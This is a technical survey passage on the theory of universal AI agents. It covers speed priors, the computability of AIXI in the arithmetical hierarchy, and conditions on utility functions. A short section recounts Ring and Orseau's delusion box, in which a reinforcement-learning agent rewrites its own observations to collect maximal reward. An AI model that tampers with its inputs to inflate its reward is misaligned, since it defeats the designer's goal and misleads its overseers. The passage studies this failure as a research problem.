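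This condition is much more restrictive than AIXI's. Printing $n$ bits takes at least $n$ steps, so the total probability that $S_{\text{Fast}}$ assigns to all sequences of length $n$ falls at least as fast as $1/n$, up to a constant. An environment that is certain to continue forever assigns them a total probability of 1. The speed prior therefore can't dominate any such environment, even a deterministic one. Filan and colleagues obtained their loss bounds by allowing the ratio of the environment's probability to the prior's to grow polynomially.

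The shrinking total also affects planning. Suppose one program carries nearly all the weight and needs $n^3$ steps to print $n$ percepts. An agent that uses $S_{Kt}$ and has received $n$ percepts then assigns a probability of about 1/8 to receiving another $n$. Expectimax counts no reward for the missing 7/8, so the agent plans as if the world were likely to end. In effect, the prior adds a second discount to the one the designer chose. Rescaling the probabilities of the next percept to add up to one would remove this extra discount but would also change the predictor.

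The bounds of Filan and colleagues apply to sequences that do not depend on the predictions. Extending them to an agent would require giving each program the agent's actions as input and proving the bounds again for the percepts. Even then, the new bounds would not cover actions the agent never tries, a limitation shared by Bayesian agents in general.

The negative results carry over to agents more easily. An environment can give an agent a reward of 1 each time it correctly guesses the next bit of a sequence, so an agent that succeeds there is also a successful predictor. Legg makes this connection and concludes that very powerful computable reinforcement learners must be complex. The argument against polynomial-time predictors carries over in the same way, and it can also be made against agents more directly.

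In the worst case, planning would not move an agent based on $S_{\text{Fast}}$ into a higher complexity class, because its predictor takes exponential time and planning with it also takes exponential time if the horizon is at most proportional to the length of the history. But in a deterministic polynomial-time environment, where the predictor takes only polynomial time, planning can make a large difference. Suppose the environment is a long series of formula games. Once the history has left nearly all the predictor's weight on that environment, predicting the outcome of any given actions takes polynomial time, but choosing the best actions still requires solving the formulas.

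## 2009 to 2025: what the utility function must satisfy

The agents described so far receive their utility as rewards in their percepts. But a designer may care about something that can't be read from any single percept, such as whether a bridge stood for 20 years. The agent then needs a utility function $u$ that assigns a number to a whole history, and it has to compute that number itself.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes four agents, first defined by Orseau and Ring, that differ mainly in their utility function. For a reinforcement-learning agent, $u(h)$ is the latest reward. A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 at the step when it reaches its goal, so computing its utility takes as long as testing for the goal. A prediction-seeking agent gets 1 whenever it predicts the next observation correctly, and a knowledge-seeking agent prefers histories to which its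 predictor assigned low probability. The last two agents have to run the predictor to compute their utility.

### Hard plans and hard choices

An efficiently computable utility function can make planning hard even in a trivial environment. Suppose the percepts are fair coin tosses whatever the agent does, so the correct prediction is always probability one half. The utility is 1 if the actions and tosses together make a given formula true, and 0 otherwise. This is Papadimitriou's game against nature with the formula moved from the environment into the utility function, and planning is still PSPACE-hard. If the utility function checks an interactive proof instead, even roughly approximating the best plan is PSPACE-hard.

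Betting on the weather was easy because the bets did not change the weather. Here the actions don't change the coin tosses either, but the utility no longer splits into a separate payment for each step, because whether it is good to set $x_1$ to true depends on all the other variables.

An efficient utility function does not make the worst case worse, though. Over a finite horizon, a designer can replace the environment with one that gives the same percepts and adds $u(h)$ as a reward at the last step. If $u$ takes polynomial time, the new environment is as efficient as the old one, and the depth-first search still uses polynomial memory.

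A utility function that is hard to compute can make even a single choice hard. Suppose an agent has one step left and a logical formula in its history. Going left has a utility of 1/2, and going right has a utility of 1 if some assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. The agent has nothing to predict and no later steps to plan, but it can't choose correctly without deciding whether the formula is satisfiable. If the utility of going right instead depends on whether a program in the history ever halts, no computable agent chooses correctly in every case.

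However, a utility function can be hard to compute without making the choice hard, because the agent only has to know which action is better. For example, if a formula's being satisfiable would add the same amount to the utility of two actions, the agent can choose between them without checking whether it is satisfiable.

### Continuity

Many tasks have no last step, so their utility depends on an infinite history, which no program can read to the end. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) therefore calls a utility function computable if a program can compute lower and upper bounds on the utility from each finite prefix of the history, and both bounds converge to the true utility as the prefix grows.

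Such a function must be continuous: a long enough prefix of a history fixes its utility to any desired accuracy. A program that computes the utility to within 0.01 must stop after finitely many steps, so it reads only a finite prefix. It gives the same answer for every history with that prefix, so the utilities of all these histories lie within 0.02 of each other. Discounted rewards meet this condition. No program can compute a utility that is 1 if the agent ever presses a button and 0 if it never does, because both values remain possible however many steps pass without a press.

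With finitely many actions and percepts, a single prefix length works for all histories. If some prefix at every length left the utility uncertain by more than $\varepsilon$, these prefixes would form an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each node. By Kőnig's lemma, the tree would contain an infinite path. Along that path, the bounds on the utility would never come within $\varepsilon$ of each other, which contradicts computability.

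Every computable utility function therefore has an effective horizon for any tolerance $\varepsilon$, as discounted rewards do. A program can find this horizon by checking all prefixes of length 1, then 2, and so on. If the predictor is also computable and its probabilities add up to one, a program can then compute an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy by running expectimax over that many steps.

The horizon may still be far too long for planning. If the reward at step $k$ has weight $1/\bigl((k+1)\ln^2(k+1)\bigr)$, the weights have a finite sum, but the first $4 \times 10^{20}$ steps account for only about 99% of it, so an agent with a tolerance of 0.01 has to look that far ahead. An efficient utility function should therefore be fast to compute, and a short prefix should nearly determine its value.

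If the utility function is not continuous, there may be no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an environment that gives a reward only once, the first time the agent takes action 1. The reward is $1 - 1/t$ if this happens at step $t$. Acting at step 100 earns 0.99 and acting at step 1,000 earns 0.999, so acting one step later is always better, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing. A designer who accepts a loss of 0.01 can tell the agent to act at step 100.

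If the utility function is continuous, an optimal policy exists. Some sequence of policies has values that approach the highest possible value. Because there are finitely many actions, some subsequence of these policies eventually agrees on what to do after any given history. The agreed actions define a limit policy, and by continuity its value is the limit of the policies' values, so it is optimal. The utility function in the example is not continuous, because policies that act later and later have values approaching 1, but their limit, the policy that never acts, has value 0.

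A best policy exists whenever the utility function is continuous, but some discontinuous utility functions have one too. For example, a utility function that is 1 if the agent ever presses a button and 0 otherwise is discontinuous, but an agent that can press the button maximizes it by doing so immediately.

### Unbounded utility

De Blanc studied agents whose utility has no upper limit. His theorem applies to agents that, like AIXI, give every computable environment a positive probability. It also assumes that one can compute a positive lower bound on each environment's probability from that environment's program. For the universal mixture, the program's length gives such a bound.

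The utility function in the theorem depends only on percepts, and for any number $m$, a program can find a finite sequence of percepts that guarantees a utility above $m$. De Blanc proved that the expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If a program can likewise guarantee a utility below any given number, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. In either case, the agent can't use expected utility to choose between policies.

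The proof uses environments that deliver enormous utilities. If a utility of $10^{10^{10}}$ takes 100 extra bits to specify, those bits reduce the environment's weight by a factor of only about $10^{30}$. More generally, let $B(j)$ be the largest number that any of the first $j$ programs in some list prints. $B$ exceeds every computable function infinitely often, because otherwise a program could compute a number larger than its own output.

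For each of these record numbers, de Blanc constructs an environment that repeats the percepts the agent has already seen and then produces percepts with at least that much utility. The probabilities of these environments have a computable lower bound, so they can't always shrink as fast as the utilities grow. Utility times probability is at least 1 for infinitely many environments, so the sum has no finite value. The constructed environments ignore the agent's actions, so the argument covers every policy. They also match whatever the agent has observed, so no amount of evidence rules them out.

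The theorem's scope depends on the percepts. If there are only finitely many, every computable utility function is bounded, because some finite prefix length fixes the utility to within 1 and there are only finitely many prefixes of that length. De Blanc allows infinitely many percepts, so a computable utility function can be unbounded, such as the number on a display of unlimited size. But his theorem does not require the utility function to be computable on every history. With two percepts, silence and an alarm, the utility could be the number of steps before the first alarm, or 0 if the alarm never sounds. This function is discontinuous at endless silence, but the theorem still applies because a program can find percepts that guarantee any given utility.

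De Blanc suggests a smaller class of environments as a possible solution, but restricting the class to efficient environments is not enough. An efficient environment can simulate one more step of some program at each time step and sound the alarm when the program halts. Each step needs very little computation, but the longest running time among the first $j$ programs that halt also outgrows every computable function. The expected wait for the alarm is therefore infinite under any prior that gives these environments positive weights with a computable lower bound.

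We can penalize running time, much as the speed priors do, by dividing each environment's weight by the time until its alarm. The expected wait is then finite, but the expected square of the wait is still infinite.

De Blanc also considers an uncomputable utility function, the length of the shortest program that prints the percepts. It is unbounded, but every policy has a finite expected utility. He considers bounding the utility function the simplest approach. Discounted rewards between 0 and 1 are bounded and continuous, so AIXI has neither problem. But with a bounded utility function, an agent close to the maximum gains almost nothing from any further improvement, even one its designer would consider large.

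### When the model stops predicting

The universal mixture is a semimeasure, so its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than one. Wyeth and Hutter examine two interpretations of the missing probability. It could be the chance that the interaction ends or the agent dies, in which case the designer must assign utilities to finite histories as well as infinite ones. Or it could represent ignorance, meaning that the history continues but the model doesn't predict how.

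For the second interpretation, Wyeth and Hutter consider every way of distributing the missing probability over the possible continuations, and value a policy by the worst one. This is equivalent to assigning a finite history the lowest utility of any infinite history that extends it. The resulting average is a Choquet integral, a form of expectation for non-additive probabilities.

If the rewards are never negative and can be 0, the two interpretations lead to the same values for ordinary discounted rewards, because the worst continuation and death both give zero reward. In another of their examples, the interpretations differ. The agent can take action 1 or 2, the reward equals the action's number, and the discount weights are $2^{-t}$. Each time the agent takes action 2, the interaction ends with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives.

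| Policy | Value if missing probability means death | Value if it means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The smallest possible reward in this environment is 1, so even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. An agent takes action 2 if it interprets the missing probability as ignorance, and action 1 if it interprets it as death. When rewards are negative, an agent can prefer death because it stops the losses. Martin, Everitt and Hutter described such suicidal agents in 2016.

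The interpretation also affects computability. A program approximates a semimeasure from below, so its probability estimates can only rise as it runs. Under the ignorance interpretation, each increase moves probability from the worst continuation of a history to a particular continuation, which never lowers the estimated value. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if the utility function is continuous, non-negative and lower semicomputable, the value is lower semicomputable too, both for a policy whose interaction with the environment has lower semicomputable probabilities and for the optimal policy. Under the death interpretation, an increase can lower the estimated value, for example when it moves probability from death to survival with negative rewards. The value is then not lower semicomputable in general.

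AIXItl depends on lower semicomputability because it selects programs by proven lower bounds on their value. According to Wyeth and Hutter, this property can help prove that AIXItl converges, depending on the strength of its proof system. The property does not directly improve what is known about approximating AIXI itself.

They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the agent's chance of death, and they concede that ignorance alone does not justify planning for the worst case. A designer can avoid the choice by using a predictor whose probabilities always sum to one, as MC-AIXI does, but the speed priors lose probability at every length.

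### Utilities over hidden states

De Blanc thinks his most questionable assumption is that utility depends only on percepts. He compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends, not about the family and friends themselves.

Ring and Orseau had illustrated the problem with a delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. As Hibbard recounts their argument, a reinforcement-learning agent can get a reward of 1 at every step from the box. If it expects an average reward of 0.8 without the box, then by their bounds it prefers the box once it is more than about 83% confident that the box exists.

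Hibbard proposes to define utility over the inferred state of the world instead. The agent first finds $q_0$, the single most probable program for its history $h$, where the program may use randomness. It then averages over the sequences $z$ of internal states that the program may have gone through:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z).$$

In the simplest case, the utility depends on one yes/no variable at one time step, and the expected utility is a sum of two terms. In general, the sum has one term for every sequence of states, and a model with 10 states has $10^{50}$ sequences over 50 steps. If the utility adds up separate contributions from each step, the program only needs the probability of each state at each step, which standard methods compute from a table of transition probabilities with a few thousand multiplications.

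When the states are large and the model is a program, inferring the hidden state from the history can be hard even if prediction is easy. For example, suppose the earlier environment shows the product of two large primes and then sends only blank percepts, so every later prediction is trivial. The agent has to bet on one binary digit of the smaller prime, and its utility is 1 if the bet is right. An agent that could win this bet for every digit could factor the product. The predictor is fast, the utility is easy to compute from the primes, and the agent has no future to plan for, so the difficulty lies in inferring the primes from their product.

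In 2012, Alex Mennen proposed a related variant of AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter cite among earlier alternatives to reward. Its utility function takes an environment program $q$ and the agent's actions $a$ as input, so it can depend on anything that happens inside the program. The agent maximizes the weighted average of $U(q, a)$ over all programs that fit the history, where a program of length $|q|$ has weight $2^{-|q|}$.

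This can make a mixture much slower to use. Context tree weighting can average over a huge number of trees because prediction requires only their combined probability. If each tree had its own arbitrary utility, the agent would have to evaluate the trees separately. Averaging $U$ over the programs that fit each history always gives an equivalent utility function over histories, but computing that average takes the same work.

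Two programs can produce the same percepts for all possible actions and still have different internal states. No observation distinguishes them, so the prior alone determines how much each one's utility counts. An agent that predicts its percepts perfectly can therefore be permanently wrong about its utility. Hibbard's agent uses only the most probable program, even when another program is almost as probable.

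Finally, the designer must specify the utility function before the agent has learned a model. Hibbard suggests giving the agent descriptions, such as text or images of particular people, and having it look for matching structures in the model it learns. Until the model is good enough, the agent follows a separate training utility function that rewards learning. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard says the approach can't work in arbitrary environments but should work for agents designed for the physical world. He supports the approach with two simple examples but does not prove that a broad class of agents avoids delusion.

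### Demski's case against computable utility

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues that a rational agent's utility need not be a computable function of the state of the world. He criticizes a view he calls reductive utility, in which a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe and an agent's preferences are a computable function from worlds to numbers. One reason to hold this view is that the agent has to calculate with its utility function.

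Demski's counterexample again involves a button. Pressing it at any time has a utility of 10, and never pressing it has a utility of −10. Demski thinks a rational agent might have this preference, but the function is discontinuous and therefore not computable.

As an alternative, he describes a framework by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. The agent assigns probabilities and expected utilities directly to events, such as "I press the button tomorrow", so it never has to evaluate a complete world. These numbers must be consistent. For example, the expected utility of an event must equal the average of the expected utilities of the different ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities given the event.

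Suppose the agent initially thinks it will press the button at step $t$ with probability $2^{-(t+1)}$, and never with probability 1/2. Its expected utility is 0. After three steps without a press, the probability that it will ever press falls to 1/9 and its expected utility to about −7.8. Pressing now always has a utility of 10, so the agent presses immediately. These numbers are easy to compute, although the utility function is uncomputable.

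*A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* (Lopez-Wild, 2024) starts from the agent's preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function. On one interpretation, this function is only an observer's description of the agent, and the agent need not calculate any utilities. A computable agent could then have an uncomputable utility function. Lopez-Wild asks which further conditions guarantee a computable one. He considers computability a realistic and permissive assumption about actual agents, since humans and existing algorithms probably satisfy even stricter limits.

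In a review of Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy questions whether anyone needs uncomputable utility functions when the theory of computable ones is still poorly understood. She also argues that Demski's example works only because its probabilities are simple. Suppose instead that the environment picks a random program at the start and presses the button at step $n$ if the program halts after exactly $n$ steps. A simulator can sample this environment in polynomial time. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, which no program can compute to arbitrary accuracy, so the expected utility is uncomputable too.

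Kosoy's example shows why continuity matters for an agent that must work in many environments. If the utility function is computable, its effective horizon lets a program compute the expected utility of any computable policy in every computable environment. If the function is discontinuous, whether a program can do this depends on the environment, and it can be impossible even in an environment that can be sampled efficiently.

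Demski acknowledges a related limit in his own preferred approach. It uses logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and gradually improving them. If waiting has a real benefit, an agent using this approach might put off pressing the button forever while still believing that it will eventually press it.

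## 2015 to 2018: exactly how incomputable AIXI is

AIXI's universal mixture has no time limit, and no program can compute it exactly. Running time is therefore the wrong measure for AIXI, and the question is whether planning makes the agent more incomputable than its predictor. Leike and Hutter worked out most of the answer in a 2015 paper. Their other paper that year, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, classified the incomputability of the predictor alone. Their 2017 journal article, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, merged the two papers.

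### The arithmetical hierarchy

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks yes/no questions by how often their statement alternates between "there is" and "for all". The condition that follows these phrases must be one a program can check in finite time, such as whether program $p$ has printed $i$ bits after $k$ steps.

| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\Sigma_1$ | there is a $k$ | $p$ halts at some step $k$ |
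| $\Pi_1$ | for all $k$ | $p$ is still running after every number of steps $k$ |
| $\Sigma_2$ | there is an $i$ such that for all $k$ | $p$ eventually stops printing: after any number of steps $k$, it has printed at most $i$ bits |
| $\Pi_2$ | for all $i$ there is a $k$ | $p$ prints forever: it reaches $i$ bits after some number of steps $k$ |
| $\Sigma_3$ | there is an $n$ such that for all $i$ there is a $k$ | on some input $n$, $p$ prints forever |
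| $\Pi_3$ | for all $n$ there is an $i$ such that for all $k$ | on every input $n$, $p$ eventually stops printing |

A question is in $\Delta_n$ if it is in both $\Sigma_n$ and $\Pi_n$. The $\Delta_1$ questions are those that a program can decide by searching in parallel for a reason to answer yes and a reason to answer no, one of which must exist. The $\Delta_2$ questions are the limit-computable ones, such as whether one program halts while another runs forever.

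Each level is the level below with the addition of a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given program halts. With this device, a computer could test whether $p$ prints forever by checking, for $i = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, whether $p$ ever prints $i$ bits. The test would stop only if $p$ failed one of these checks, just as an ordinary computer's test of whether $p$ runs forever stops only if $p$ halts.

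A probability's level in the arithmetical hierarchy is the level of the question "Does it exceed a given fraction?" This question is $\Sigma_1$ for a lower semicomputable probability, such as the universal mixture's, because computable estimates that rise toward the probability eventually pass the fraction if the answer is yes.

Leike and Hutter require an ideal agent to be limit computable, meaning at $\Delta_2$ or below, so that an ordinary computer can approximate it through successive guesses that eventually settle on the right answer. This requirement is very weak because it doesn't limit how long the guesses take to settle. For some limit-computable questions, that time grows faster than any computable function of the question's length.

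### The level of Solomonoff's predictor

An agent needs the probability of the next percept, which is a ratio of two sequence probabilities. Suppose the programs found so far for a sequence have a total weight of 0.4, and those that continue it with a 1 have a weight of 0.2. The estimated probability of a 1 is then 0.5. If the search finds another program with weight 0.1 that continues with a 0, the estimate falls to 0.4. If it then finds one with weight 0.1 that continues with a 1, the estimate rises back to 0.5. The ratio can move in either direction even though its numerator and denominator only rise. It converges, so Solomonoff's conditional predictor is in $\Delta_2$.

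The conditional predictor isn't lower semicomputable. If a program could approach its probabilities from below, another program could use it to construct a sequence in rounds. In each round, the second program searches for a continuation after which the predictor gives 0 a probability above one half, appends that continuation, and then appends a 1. The search always succeeds because a long enough run of zeros is such a continuation. The finished sequence is computable, so the predictor should eventually give every next bit a probability close to 1. But it gives the 1 at the end of every round a probability below one half, which is a contradiction. This proof, due to Sterkenburg, replaced a longer one in the Leike and Hutter article of 2017.

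The mixture loses some probability to programs that print a few bits and then stop. There are two ways to repair this. Solomonoff's method rescales the next bit's probabilities at every step so that they add up to one, and the result is still limit computable. The other method removes all programs that do not print forever, which Leike and Hutter show can produce a predictor that is not limit computable.

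The proof uses a universal computer with a special program $p_n$ for every $n$, whose code is $n+2$ bits long. The program prints $n+1$ ones and a zero. It then works through the cases of the $n$th statement of the form "for all $i$ there is a $k$", printing another zero each time it confirms a case, so it prints forever exactly when the statement is true. Apart from these special programs, the computer treats every sequence and its bitwise opposite alike. Once programs that stop printing are removed, the probabilities of $1^{n+1}0$ and $0^{n+1}1$ differ by $2^{-n-2}$ if the statement is true and are equal if it is false. If a program's successive guesses converged to both probabilities, they could be used to make guesses that converge to the correct answer to every $\Pi_2$ question, which is impossible.

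### From values to actions

Let $V^*(ha)$ be the expected reward if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$ and acts optimally from then on. Like a conditional prediction, this value is a ratio. The numerator adds up the discounted rewards of the possible futures, each multiplied by its probability, and the denominator contains the probability of $h$. A longer computation can only raise the probability estimates, and looking further ahead can only add to the numerator because no reward is negative. The ratio is therefore limit computable, even with an infinite horizon.

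Limit-computable values do not by themselves give a limit-computable choice of action. If two actions are tied at 0.7, small fluctuations in the guesses can keep reversing their order forever, and a program that always picks the action with the highest current guess never settles. It does settle if it switches only when another action's guess is higher by more than some margin $\delta$. Once all guesses are within $\delta/4$ of the true values, every switch raises the true value of the chosen action by at least $\delta/2$, so only finitely many more can occur. The final choice is within $\delta$ of the best. Leike and Hutter round the values to a grid for a similar effect.

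Small losses at successive steps add up, so the margin has to shrink. With a margin of $\varepsilon/2^k$ at step $k$, the total loss is at most $\varepsilon$. This gives the first of two general theorems, which states that if the optimal value function is in $\Delta_n$, then some $\varepsilon$-optimal policy is in $\Delta_n$ too. Leike and Hutter add that $\varepsilon$ can fall to zero over time at any computable rate, so the restriction to $\varepsilon$-optimal policies is mild.

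An exactly optimal policy may be one level higher, even if every value is computable. Suppose the history shows a program, and the agent must choose left or right. Both actions have a value of 1/2, except that if the program halts after $s$ steps and prints the name of an action, that action's value is higher by $2^{-s-1}$. A computer can find both values to any accuracy, but if the program never halts, the values are equal, and a computer that waits for a difference between them will wait forever. No computable policy always chooses correctly, because a program could run the policy on a history that shows the program itself, and then print the name of the other action.

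This adds at most one level, by the second theorem. One value is greater than another if a fraction lies strictly between them, so for values in $\Delta_n$, "greater than" is a $\Sigma_n$ question and "at least as great as" is a $\Pi_n$ question. Computing a policy that breaks ties by a fixed order of preference requires answering both kinds of question, so the policy is in $\Delta_{n+1}$. Katayama's agent avoids this step with probability 1 because the random digits in its prior weights break the ties.

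Leike and Hutter apply both theorems to three kinds of environment model. A problem is $\Pi_2$-hard if a computable procedure translates every $\Pi_2$ question into it, and likewise for the other levels.

| Environment model | Predicting the next percept | $\varepsilon$-optimal policy | Exactly optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| known, computable, never ends | $\Delta_1$ | $\Delta_1$ | $\Delta_2$ |
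| known, lower semicomputable | $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_2$, and $\Sigma_1$-hard for some environments | $\Delta_3$, and $\Pi_2$-hard for some environments |
| universal mixture (AIXI) | $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_2$, and $\Sigma_1$-hard for some universal computers | $\Delta_3$, never computable, and $\Sigma_1$-hard for some universal computers |

An $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI is thus at the same level as Solomonoff's conditional predictor. Approximate planning does not raise the level, because this scale does not count running time and even an exponentially large search is finite. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) instead notes that the universal mixture is lower semicomputable and AIXI is not. But that comparison uses the mixture's probabilities of whole sequences, while the agent uses conditional probabilities, which for Solomonoff's predictor are not lower semicomputable either.

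### A choice that depends on whether a program prints forever

The $\Pi_2$-hardness in the table comes from a single environment. The proof works for any statement of the form "for all $i$ there is a $k$"; the description below uses printing programs as an example.

1. It secretly draws a number $i$, which is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8 and so on.
2. It shows the agent a random number of ones and then a zero. If there are $n$ ones, the rest of the game is about the $n$th program in some list. Every program has a chance of coming up, since $n$ ones have probability $2^{-n-1}$. There are no rewards so far.
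3. The agent goes left or right. After right, it gets a reward of 1 at every step forever.
4. After left, the environment runs the program until it has printed $i$ bits, and then also pays 1 forever. If the program never prints $i$ bits, no further percept arrives.

The environment is lower semicomputable, because a computer can raise the probability of the rewards for going left once the program has printed enough bits. Going right has a value of 1. If the program prints forever, going left also has a value of 1. If the program stops after $L$ bits, going left gives a reward only when $i \le L$, so its value is $1 - 2^{-(L+1)}$. For a program that stops after 9 bits, this is about 0.999.

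Suppose the agent prefers left in a tie. An exactly optimal agent then goes left if the program prints forever and right if it stops printing, so choosing its action requires deciding a $\Pi_2$ question. No limit-computable policy can make this choice correctly for every program. The task is much easier for an agent with a tolerance of 0.01, because it can treat a program that stops after 9 bits like one that never stops.

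Going right is always optimal in this environment, so an agent that breaks ties in favor of right needs no computation. A modified environment removes this shortcut by using two programs, at most one of which ever stops printing. The rewards after going left depend on the first program and those after going right depend on the second, so an optimal agent must avoid the action whose program stops. For a suitable list of such pairs, no limit-computable policy does so every time, whatever its rule for ties.

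### Rewards before the end

The levels in the table depend on how one defines value when a history can end. Hutter's 2005 book used an iterative definition, which fixes a distant step $m$, averages the total reward over all histories that last until $m$, and then lets $m$ grow:

$$W_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_{t:m}}\Bigl(\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma_k r_k\Bigr)\,\nu(e_{t:m}\mid h_{<t}a_{t:m}).$$

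The recursive definition, which the table assumes, multiplies each reward only by the probability that the history gets as far as that reward:

$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k\ge t}\;\sum_{e_{t:k}}\gamma_k r_k\,\nu(e_{t:k}\mid h_{<t}a_{t:k}).$$

The two definitions agree if every history continues forever. Leike and Hutter show the difference with an environment that offers two actions. The first gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The second gives a small reward, say 0.01, and the environment continues forever without further rewards. The first action is worth 100 times as much as the second under the recursive definition, but nothing under the iterative one, because no history that contains its reward lasts until a distant step $m$. An iterative agent therefore chooses the second action. It does not maximize expected reward, because it counts only the futures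 in which it survives forever.

The iterative definition also raises the level of incomputability. More computing time raises the estimate in both the recursive and iterative formulas. A longer horizon also raises it in the recursive formula, but can lower it in the iterative one when some histories end. Determining the value requires knowing which histories go on forever, which is a $\Pi_2$ question.

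This affects even approximate agents. Suppose going right gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. If the agent goes left, the environment waits before each percept until a given program has printed another bit, then gives a reward of 1. Under the iterative definition, going left is worth 1 if the program prints forever and 0 if it stops, so even an agent with a tolerance of 0.4 has to determine whether the program ever stops. Under the recursive definition with a discount of 0.95, going left is worth almost exactly 1 even if the program stops after 1,000 bits.

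With iterative value, an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy is in $\Delta_3$ and an exactly optimal one is in $\Delta_4$, each one level higher than before. The lower bounds also rise. In some known environment, an exactly optimal iterative agent has to solve $\Sigma_3$-hard problems, such as whether a program prints forever on at least one input. A secret draw picks the input in that environment, and the action that depends on the program has positive value exactly when the program prints forever on at least one input. If the agent has a fixed last step $m$, the formula has no limit, and Leike and Hutter find the same levels for both definitions.

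The 2015 paper presented the iterative agent as the default and the recursive one as the remedy. The 2017 article restates everything in terms of recursive value, which also removes the need to treat finite and infinite lifetimes separately. It fixes a problem Daniel Filan found in the definition of environments and another Manlio Valenti found in the proof about iterative value, but none of the levels changed. Leike and Hutter also warn against a natural alternative definition of environments, in which a program only has to approach each conditional probability of the next percept from below. Under that definition, the universal mixture over all such environments is no longer lower semicomputable, so the results for AIXI would not follow.

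The abstracts of both papers state without qualification that AIXI is not limit computable, but the theorems prove this only for iterative AIXI on a specially constructed universal computer. For recursive AIXI, they prove only that an exactly optimal policy is in $\Delta_3$ and not computable, which leaves open whether it is limit computable. The environment with the printing programs does not answer this question, because it relies on exact ties. In a universal mixture, infinitely many other environments contribute to the value of each action and may break the tie.

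### Why no AIXI is computable

One lower bound holds for every universal computer. Suppose some computable policy $\pi$ is optimal for the universal mixture. Then a computable environment can run $\pi$ alongside the agent and compare their actions. It gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do, and a reward of 1 at every step after the first deviation.

This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight $w$ in the mixture. An agent that follows $\pi$ in this environment receives only zeros. The probability that the mixture assigns to this run of zeros can only fall as the run grows, but it never falls below $w$, because the environment gives every zero probability 1. The probability therefore converges to a positive limit, so the mixture's probability that following $\pi$ will bring only more zeros approaches 1, and its estimate of the value of $\pi$ goes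 to zero.

The environment has made no prediction errors, so its weight after Bayesian updating is still at least $w$. Deviating from $\pi$ in this environment would bring a reward of 1 forever, so deviating always has a value of at least $w$ under the mixture. Once the estimated value of $\pi$ has fallen below $w$, deviating is better and $\pi$ is not optimal, which contradicts the assumption. The argument works however small $w$ is, although with $w = 2^{-1000}$ the estimated value takes longer to fall below $w$.

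The proof inverts the agent's rewards much as the matching argument for speed priors inverts a predictor's bits, and it also applies to efficient agents. If a polynomial-time policy were optimal for a mixture that gives positive weight to every polynomial-time environment, an environment that runs this policy once per step would also take polynomial time. The mixture would therefore include that environment, and the same contradiction would follow. An agent that is optimal for a mixture of all polynomial-time environments therefore needs more than polynomial time. Unlike the results on planning with a known model, this conclusion does not depend on whether P differs from PSPACE.

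Fixing a time limit for all environments in advance avoids the contradiction for agents, as it does for predictors. Accepting an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy also avoids it if $w$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, because the agent can then ignore the hostile environment and still be $\varepsilon$-optimal. Reflective oracles, which later work uses to put agents and environments in one class, avoid the contradiction by randomizing.

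### Results for specially chosen computers

The known lower bound for $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI depends on the choice of universal computer. Leike and Hutter start from an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$ and construct an environment $\nu$ that behaves like $\xi$ until the observations consist of some number of ones followed by a zero. The number of ones identifies a program. If the agent then goes left, it receives a reward of 1/2 forever. If it goes right and the program halts, it receives a reward of 1 forever. If it goes right and the program never halts, $\nu$ produces no further percepts.

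They then form the new mixture $\tfrac12\nu + \tfrac18\xi$, which is also a universal mixture, for a different universal computer. Up to the signal, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions, so their relative weights have not changed when the agent has to choose. The contributions to each value are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| program halts | at most $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac18 = \tfrac38$ | at least $\tfrac12$ |
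| program runs forever | at least $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac14$ | at most $\tfrac18$ |

In both cases the better action leads by at least 1/8, whatever $\xi$ contributes. An agent with a tolerance of 1/9 must therefore choose the better action. Since which action is better depends on whether the program halts, even an approximate AIXI solves the halting problem on this computer.

The construction works because $\nu$ has a weight of one half. On a typical universal computer, an environment like this would have a tiny weight, and an agent with a tolerance of 1/9 could ignore it. The $\Pi_2$ bound for $\varepsilon$-optimal iterative AIXI has the same limitation, and so does the proof that removing programs which stop printing leads beyond limit computability. Leike and Hutter leave open whether this last result holds for every universal computer. They also ask whether some universal mixture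 gives iterative AIXI infinitely many ties, which would raise its lower bound, or only finitely many, which would reduce its upper bound.

### A limit-computable agent that explores

An $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI meets Leike and Hutter's requirement, but it is optimal only according to its own mixture, and it may stop exploring too early. A stronger standard, weak asymptotic optimality, compares the agent with the best policy for the environment it actually faces. The gap between the agent's value and the best possible value, averaged over time, must go to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment. AIXI does not meet this standard, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a limit-computable agent that does.

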